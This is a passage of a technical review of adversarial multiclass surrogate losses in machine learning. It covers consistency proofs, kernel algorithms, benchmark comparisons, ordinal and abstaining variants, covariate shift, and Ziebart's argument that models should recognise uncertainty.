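A classifier is universally consistent if its error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the number of training examples grows, whatever the distribution of the data. Fathony and colleagues prove that their classifier is universally consistent under two conditions. The features must come from a universal kernel, which can approximate any continuous function, and the penalty on large parameters must shrink to zero as the sample size $n$ grows, but more slowly than $1/n$.

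Doğan and colleagues show that Weston–Watkins and the simpler one-vs-all method, which trains a separate classifier for each label, can also be universally consistent without a Fisher consistent loss, given suitable settings of the penalty.

Neither kind of consistency guarantees anything about small samples or restricted models. Suppose a clinic classifies patients by a single measurement $x$, which is −1 for patients with no pneumonia, 0 for mild cases and 1 for severe cases. There are equal numbers of each, and every potential must be a straight line. The lines $-2x$, $1$ and $2x$ classify everyone correctly, with an adversarial loss of zero. For a Lee–Lin–Wahba loss of zero, the potential of "mild" would have to be at most −1 at both ends and at least 2 in the middle, which is impossible for a straight line. The lines that minimise this loss give "mild" a potential of −1 everywhere, so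 the classifier never predicts it and gets a third of the patients wrong, even though the loss is Fisher consistent.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) addresses restricted models directly. It studies bounds on how far a model's error can be from the best in its class, given how close its surrogate loss is to the minimum. It shows that, in general, no useful bound of this kind exists for Crammer–Singer with the hinge, and it also has a negative result for Weston–Watkins. This counts against two of the rivals, but it does not establish a bound for the adversarial loss.

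### Kernels and constraint generation

The conditions for universal consistency require a very rich set of features, which a computer can't list one by one. A kernel $K(x,x')$ computes the dot product of two patients' feature lists from their measurements $x$ and $x'$, without constructing the lists. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, is close to 1 for similar patients and close to 0 for very different ones.

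The 2018 article gives a simple training algorithm of this kind, based on an existing method called PEGASOS. It keeps a running record $\alpha_i$ for each training patient, with one number per label. At each step it picks a patient at random, finds the adversary's probabilities by sorting, and adds them to that patient's record after subtracting 1 from the entry for the true label. For the patient with potentials $(1.0,\,0.6,\,-0.5)$, the addition is $(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0)$. After $t$ steps with penalty $\lambda$, the potential of label $j$ for any patient $x$ is

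$$f_j(x)=-\frac{1}{\lambda t}\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,K(x_i,x),$$

so this step raises the potential of label 1 and lowers that of label 2 for all similar patients.

The 2016 paper instead solves a quadratic program in which each set $S$ gives one constraint per training example. It adds these constraints gradually, the most violated first, as Bondugula and colleagues later did for minimax risk classifiers. On 3,823 images of handwritten digits there are more than 3.9 million possible constraints. The algorithm added 7,932 of them with linear features, of which 597 affected the final classifier, and 10,072 with a Gaussian kernel, of which 2,315 did. This sparsity reduces the computation needed for predictions, because the classifier can ignore every training example that has no active constraint, whereas logistic regression can ignore almost none.

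Fathony and colleagues compare the number of constraints added with the 34,407 that a multiclass support vector machine has on the same images. One of the paper's reviewers called this comparison slightly misleading, because 34,407 is a worst-case count and few of those constraints would be active either.

### Tests on twelve datasets

The experiments used 12 public datasets with 3 to 15 labels, 4 to 90 features and 74 to 4,435 training examples. Fathony and colleagues randomly split each dataset into training and test sets 20 times, and tuned each method's settings by cross-validation on the first split. They also counted the datasets on which each method was the best or not significantly worse than the best by a paired t-test.

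| | Adversarial | Weston–Watkins | Crammer–Singer | Lee–Lin–Wahba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, linear features | 81.59% | 81.02% | 81.25% | 68.80% |
| Average accuracy, Gaussian kernel | 85.14% | 84.82% | 85.00% | 84.93% |
| Best or level with best, linear features | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Best or level with best, Gaussian kernel | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The gains over the two inconsistent losses are very small. With linear features, most of the lead over Weston–Watkins comes from the breast tissue dataset, which has only 74 training and 32 test examples. Without it, the lead falls from 0.57 points to about 0.2. With the Gaussian kernel, the lead over Crammer–Singer is 0.14 points, which is less than the 0.26 points that one extra correct answer per split on the breast tissue data would add to a method's overall average. When the 2018 article applied a different significance test to the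 same accuracies, the adversarial method's counts stayed at 9 and some of its rivals' counts rose by one.

The results also show little evidence that consistency itself improved accuracy. Consistency should matter most with the Gaussian kernel, whose features are rich enough for the theory to apply, but the two consistent losses averaged 85.14% and 84.93% with that kernel, and the two inconsistent ones 84.82% and 85.00%. One likely reason is that most cases in these datasets have a dominant label, so Crammer–Singer's weakness rarely shows. The red wine data should be a harder test, since no method got more than 65% of the labels right. On that dataset, the adversarial loss had the lowest accuracy with the Gaussian kernel, at 63.3%, while the other three losses got 64.2%, 64.2% and 64.7%.

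The only large difference is the 12.8 points between the adversarial loss and Lee–Lin–Wahba with linear features. Fathony and colleagues chose mostly datasets with few features, partly to show this weakness of absolute margins, so the average probably overstates how often the weakness matters. Doğan and colleagues compared nine multiclass support vector machines, but not the adversarial one. They recommended Weston–Watkins for its accuracy and fairly fast training, and one-vs-all when training time is a major concern.

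### Was the result incremental?

NIPS published six reviews of *Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2016). One reviewer's main concern was significance, since the paper mostly related an existing game to empirical risk minimisation with a rather complicated loss. The reviewer wrote that "it does appear incremental to me". Another argued that the consistency proof was not a significant contribution, because at the minimum the new loss is equivalent to the Lee–Lin–Wahba loss. Others asked for larger datasets, training times and a comparison with one-vs-all, none of which the paper had.

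When the potentials add up to zero and none is below $-1/k$, the adversarial loss is the Lee–Lin–Wahba loss with both the loss and the potentials divided by $k$. Their minimisers for three classes, $(2/3,-1/3,-1/3)$ and $(2,-1,-1)$, differ by this factor. The 2016 proof shows that the minimiser lies in this region and then solves a small linear program there. The two losses differ outside the region, where restricted models usually have to go, which is why only one of them can handle the three grades of pneumonia with straight lines.

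Fathony and colleagues argue that no earlier multiclass hinge loss was both consistent and accurate in practice. Their loss is both, works with kernels, gives sparse solutions and removes the need to solve a linear program at each step. A favourable reviewer called it the first consistent loss based on relative margins. The case is persuasive for the theory and for the faster algorithm for the 2015 game. The case for replacing Weston–Watkins or Crammer–Singer in practice is much weaker, since the accuracies are nearly the same.

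The reviewer who found the paper incremental also wondered whether the adversarial game was well motivated or ad hoc. A partial answer is that Farnia and Tse, at Stanford, found the same loss independently at about the same time. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) starts from the principle of maximum entropy. Among the distributions that match the data's averages, it chooses the one with the largest entropy, as Grünwald and Dawid define entropy for the zero-one loss. The resulting training problem has the same formula, and Farnia and Tse called the classifier the maximum entropy machine. Both derivations build on the same earlier work on games against nature, so they are not entirely separate.

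Farnia and Tse concentrated on two labels. Over 1,000 random splits of each of six datasets, their classifier had a lower error rate than a support vector machine on five, for example 17% against 22% on the "adult" data. On the sixth, about chess endgames, it had 7% against 3%. They also proved a bound on how much worst-case error a classifier adds by learning from $n$ examples instead of the true distribution:

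$$\frac{8BLM}{\epsilon\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\right).$$

Here $B$ and $L$ limit the size of the features and of the label code, $M$ is the largest possible entropy, and $\epsilon$ is the slack in the constraints. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two labels, $M$ is 1/2. With $B=L=1$, a slack of 0.1 and 95% confidence, 10,000 examples give a bound of 0.94, which gives almost no information about an error rate. A million examples reduce it to 0.094.

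## Other losses, shifted data and the claim of safer prediction

The sorting method works only for the zero-one loss. With another cost matrix, the adversary divides its probability differently and the surrogate loss changes shape. Fathony and colleagues derived formulas for several common cases in their 2018 article, again by examining the corners of the linear program.

### Ordered labels

Suppose the clinic grades pneumonia as 1 (none), 2 (mild) or 3 (severe), and a prediction costs the number of grades by which it misses. The adversarial surrogate loss for this absolute loss is

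$$\mathrm{AL}^{\text{ord}}(f,y)=\max_{i,j}\ \frac{f_i+f_j+j-i}{2}-f_y.$$

The adversary puts half its probability on label $i$ and half on label $j$, which may be the same label. This is optimal because the predictor's best reply is the median of the adversary's distribution, and the expected distance from a median is half the difference between the average labels in the upper and lower halves of the distribution. The adversary can therefore place the two halves independently, the lower one on the label with the largest $f_i-i$ and the upper one on the label with the largest $f_j+j$, and can find both labels in one pass.

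For a patient with potentials $(0.5,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, the adversary would give each grade a probability of one third under the zero-one loss. Under the absolute loss, it plays "none" and "severe" with probability one half each, so every prediction misses by one grade on average. In one equilibrium, the predictor replies with "mild" 85% of the time and "none" 15%. "Mild" is a good hedge because it never misses by more than one grade.

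For the squared distance, the adversary still uses at most two labels, but usually with unequal probabilities, and the computation grows as $k^3$.

With a Gaussian kernel, the ordinal method had an average error of 0.531 grades on eight benchmark datasets, compared with 0.566 and 0.574 for two support vector methods. More than half of that lead comes from a computer hardware dataset with 146 training examples. One of the support vector methods had an error of 0.652 on that dataset with the kernel but 0.458 with linear features, which suggests poor tuning explains part of the lead.

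### The option to abstain

A clinic may prefer to refer a doubtful patient to a specialist at a fixed cost $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2, with a cost of 1 for a wrong label, the surrogate loss is

$$\mathrm{AL}^{\text{abstain}}(f,y)=\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq j}\big[(1-\alpha)f_i+\alpha f_j+\alpha\big],\ \max_i f_i\Big\}-f_y.$$

The adversary either puts all the probability on the label with the highest potential, or gives that label $1-\alpha$ and the runner-up $\alpha$. Against the mixture, predicting the top label has an expected loss of $\alpha$, the same as abstaining.

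The predictor's output depends only on the gap between the two highest potentials. If the gap is at least 1, it predicts the top label. Otherwise it predicts that label with probability equal to the gap and abstains the rest of the time. With potentials of 1.0 for bacterial pneumonia and 0.6 for viral, it predicts bacterial 40% of the time and abstains 60% of the time. A clinic that wants a deterministic rule can abstain whenever the gap is below 1/2. The penalty for abstaining, $\alpha$, affects predictions only through the potentials learned in training.

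Fathony and colleagues tested this on the same 12 datasets as the zero-one loss, with $\alpha=1/2$. With linear features, the adversarial method's average loss was 0.186, against 0.207 for a Crammer–Singer method with an abstain option and 0.246 for a one-vs-all method. About three quarters of the lead over Crammer–Singer comes from one dataset of satellite images. On the red wine data, the adversarial method had a loss of 0.418, while the one-vs-all method's was 0.742, worse than the 0.5 it would have had by always abstaining.

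### Which losses the consistency proofs cover

The 2018 article proves Fisher consistency for two ways of making predictions. The proof for choosing the label with the highest potential requires each prediction to have a lower cost when it is right than when it is wrong, but the cost matrix need not be symmetric. If one label is the best prediction, the potentials that minimise the expected surrogate loss are a constant minus that label's row of the cost matrix. In the clinic example, where a missed case has a cost of 3 and a false alarm has a cost of 1, $\psi$ is therefore −1 when "pneumonia" is the best prediction and 3 when "clear" is. The predictor in that game stops mixing at these two values.

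If several labels tie for best, some minimising potentials still lead to one of them, but all do so only if the loss meets a further condition. The result holds for the predictor's equilibrium probabilities with any cost matrix, even when the predictor has options other than labels, such as abstaining.

Consistency distinguishes the adversarial loss less for ordered labels than for unordered ones. Nowak-Vila and colleagues proved that the max-margin loss, of which Crammer–Singer is the zero-one version, is also consistent for the absolute loss. With more than two labels, the max-margin loss can be consistent only if, for any three labels, some label lies "between" each pair, so that the losses to and from it add up to the loss between the pair. The absolute loss on the grades meets this condition, since the loss of 2 between "none" and "severe" equals 1 from "none" to "mild" plus 1 from "mild"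 to "severe". The zero-one loss and the squared distance don't meet it, because the two steps still add up to 2, but the loss between "none" and "severe" is 1 for the zero-one loss and 4 for the squared distance. The adversarial loss is consistent in all three cases.

### Whole datasets, sequences and actions

Some performance measures can't be split into a separate loss for each patient. One example is the F-measure, $2a/(2a+b+c)$, where $a$ is the number of sick patients a rule finds, $b$ is the number of false alarms and $c$ is the number of sick patients it misses. A rule that calls every patient healthy may be right for 90% of them, but its F-measure is zero. The value of one more correct diagnosis depends on the rule's other answers, so the game no longer splits into a separate game for each patient.

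In *Adversarial Prediction Games for Multivariate Losses* (2015), Wang, Xing and colleagues let each player choose labels for the whole set at once. Twenty patients with two possible labels each give 1,048,576 combinations, so the researchers use the double oracle method to avoid listing them all. It starts with a few combinations for each player, solves that smaller game, adds each player's best reply from all combinations, and repeats until neither player can improve. They applied it to the F-measure and to two measures for ranked search results. *Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (2017) extends the game to related labels, such as those that mark names in a sentence.

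Xiangli Chen, Ziebart and others used the same idea for imitation learning, in which a system learns to act from demonstrations. The predictor chooses how to act, the adversary chooses behaviour that matches measured features of the demonstrations, and the loss measures how much the predictor's behaviour differs from the adversary's. Ziebart's earlier work on taxi routes used similar constraints, but the game allows losses other than logarithmic loss.

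Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, reached the adversarial loss from the support vector machine instead. In the notation of the cost game, the max-margin loss and its correction are

$$\max_q\ \big[(Cq)_y+f\cdot q\big]-f_y\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_q\ \big[\min_i\,(Cq)_i+f\cdot q\big]-f_y.$$

The max-margin loss uses the cost of predicting the recorded label $y$ against the mixture $q$. The corrected loss instead uses the lowest cost that any prediction could achieve against $q$, which makes it the same as Ziebart's loss.

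Nowak-Vila and colleagues criticise the earlier work for giving no finite-sample bounds and for needing a new algorithm for each task, with computation that grows at least as $n^2$. They prove that for the zero-one loss with $k$ labels, a model whose expected surrogate loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an error rate within $k\varepsilon$ of the best possible. When the task is to predict a word and the loss is the share of wrong letters, the factor is 26, whatever the word's length. They also give a general algorithm and prove that its main computing step needs at most about $n\sqrt n$ repetitions, though in their experiments a number proportional to $n$ was enough.

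Their tests also compare the loss with conditional random fields, which extend logistic regression to structured labels:

| Dataset | Max-margin | Conditional random field | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image segments, 7 labels | 6.64% | 6.43% | 6.09% |
| Vehicles, 4 labels | 24.6% | 25.1% | 24.0% |
| Satellite images, 6 labels | 12.2% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Letters, 26 labels | 14.6% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
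| Character sequences | 16.2% | 16.3% | 16.2% |

The adversarial loss had a lower error than max-margin on five of seven ordinary multiclass datasets, but the conditional random field had the lowest error on four of the seven. On sequences, where a dominant label is least likely and inconsistency should hurt most, the three methods performed almost equally well. These results are therefore weak evidence for choosing the adversarial loss over plain probability models.

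All these tests used kernels. Nowak-Vila and colleagues note that their algorithm also works with a neural network, though without a guarantee of finding the best solution. In Bondugula and colleagues' tests on deep networks, the zero-one game had no consistent advantage over the logarithmic loss.

### When the data shift

The work described so far assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) dropped that assumption to handle covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of labels to inputs stays the same. For example, a clinic might train a classifier on one town's patients and then use it in another town with an older population.

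Their game uses two distributions of inputs. The training, or source, distribution supplies the feature constraints, because only those patients have recorded diagnoses. The distribution in use, or target, scores the predictor, because those are the patients it will see. With the logarithmic loss, the solution is

$$\hat P(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{src}}(x)}{P_{\text{trg}}(x)}\ \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right).$$

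This is logistic regression with the potentials multiplied by a ratio, which is large for patients who were common in training and small for those who were rare. With two labels whose potentials differ by 2, the forecasts are:

| Source density divided by target density | Probability of the favoured label |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0 | 50% |

The labels of patients far from the training data have almost no effect on the source averages, so the constraints barely limit how the adversary can set them. The safest prediction for those patients is to give each label equal probability. Logistic regression instead extends its linear pattern into regions where it has no evidence, and its confidence often grows with distance from the training data.

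The usual remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which weights each training patient by how likely that patient is in the target population relative to the source. When the shift is large, a few unusual patients dominate the total, so the fitted model varies greatly from sample to sample. Liu and Ziebart show that this method is a special case of their game, under the strong assumption that the reweighted averages hold for the target population. Their version needs only the source averages, which are easier to measure accurately.

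They compared the methods on four public datasets, drawing 50 biased training samples from each. They measured logarithmic loss in base 2, where lower is better and giving both classes equal probability scores 1. The robust method scored significantly below 1 on all four datasets. Logistic regression and importance weighting scored significantly above 1 on three, so ignoring the features and predicting equal probabilities would have been better there. On the fourth dataset, about nursery school applications, those two methods beat the more cautious robust method because the patterns they extrapolated held in the target data.

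### Ziebart's case for safety

Ziebart explained the safety argument to a general audience in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, published as *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018). He argues that statistical models are overconfident because they assume that future data will resemble past data. A detector trained on daytime images will therefore continue at night "to make strong predictions that are just inaccurate". As an illustration, Davey describes a detector that recognises 80% of objects by day and 40% on a rainy night, with no sign of a problem.

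Ziebart wants AI systems to recognise when they are uncertain and seek more information, as a human driver does by slowing down at the sight of an unfamiliar object and watching what other cars do. He proposes training the systems on messier data. Ten people asked to draw a box around a partly hidden person will probably draw ten different boxes, and a system that learns from such disagreement should expect ambiguity. Ziebart presents the work as "better building blocks" for machine learning, not as a finished safety system.

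The 2016 and 2018 papers on the surrogate losses acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round.

The interview's main evidence is a study of object detection, *ADA* (Behpour, Kitani and Ziebart, 2019). Developers often enlarge a training set by randomly shifting or resizing the correct boxes around objects. In *ADA*, an adversary chooses these changes instead. Davey reports that performance on an ImageNet task improved by over 16% compared with the best data augmentation method. An earlier version of *ADA* (2017) also reports gains of 17 and 15 percentage points over other methods, but describes an improvement over them as expected because they used no augmentation.

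These gains are large, but they concern the accuracy of boxes on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They support the claim that the game handles ambiguous labels well. Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem, and the comparisons don't involve training on daytime images and testing on nighttime ones. A detector can learn that people disagree about a box without learning to recognize conditions missing from its training data, such as rain.

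### Does the guarantee cover new settings?

The 2015 game assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so its bound on expected cost does not cover the change from day to night. The clinic with 100 patients, 10 of them with pneumonia, knows only the overall rate and calls everyone clear. The game's value, 0.30 per patient, is the bound on the clinic's expected cost. But if the 10 sick patients were also the only elderly ones, and the clinic starts to serve a nursing home where age carries the same risk, every prediction for the residents is a missed case at a cost of 3, ten times the bound.

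Liu and Ziebart's game handles this case much better. With the nursing home as the target and the same single constraint, the adversary can give elderly patients any probability of pneumonia from 0 to 100% and adjust the younger patients to keep the overall rate at 10%. The best forecast for the elderly is therefore 50%. This is above the clinic's 25% threshold, so the clinic treats them all as sick, and its loss is at most 1 per patient instead of 3.

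The covariate shift work therefore fills the part of the gap where the user can estimate the old and new distributions of the inputs. Liu and Ziebart treat that estimation as a separate problem, and their experiments used simple estimates, with limits on the ratio, on tables with 6 to 22 features. A camera image has many thousands of pixels, so estimating how likely it was in training is much harder. Their game also uses the logarithmic loss rather than a cost matrix, although *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* extends the approach to other losses. Covariate shift also does not cover kinds of objects that have no label, such as the unknown obstacle in the interview.

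The other versions of the game do not by themselves make a classifier cautious in this way. A classifier that may abstain does so when its two highest potentials are close. With linear features, the gap usually widens as a patient's measurements become more extreme, so the classifier tends to abstain least often for the most unusual patients. With a Gaussian kernel and no constant term, all potentials shrink towards zero far from the training data, so the classifier does abstain there. But the kernel causes this, and a support vector machine with the same kernel also has scores near zero there. The zero-one game's probabilities are also an unreliable warning, because they were badly calibrated in Bondugula and colleagues' tests.

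Ziebart listed some of the remaining problems in slides for the institute in January 2017. They included how to make active learning work with many features and how to develop a stronger theory of robust active learning. In active learning, a system chooses which examples to ask people about. Both problems concern how a system gets from recognising uncertainty to asking a useful question, which the interview describes as the behaviour of a safe system.
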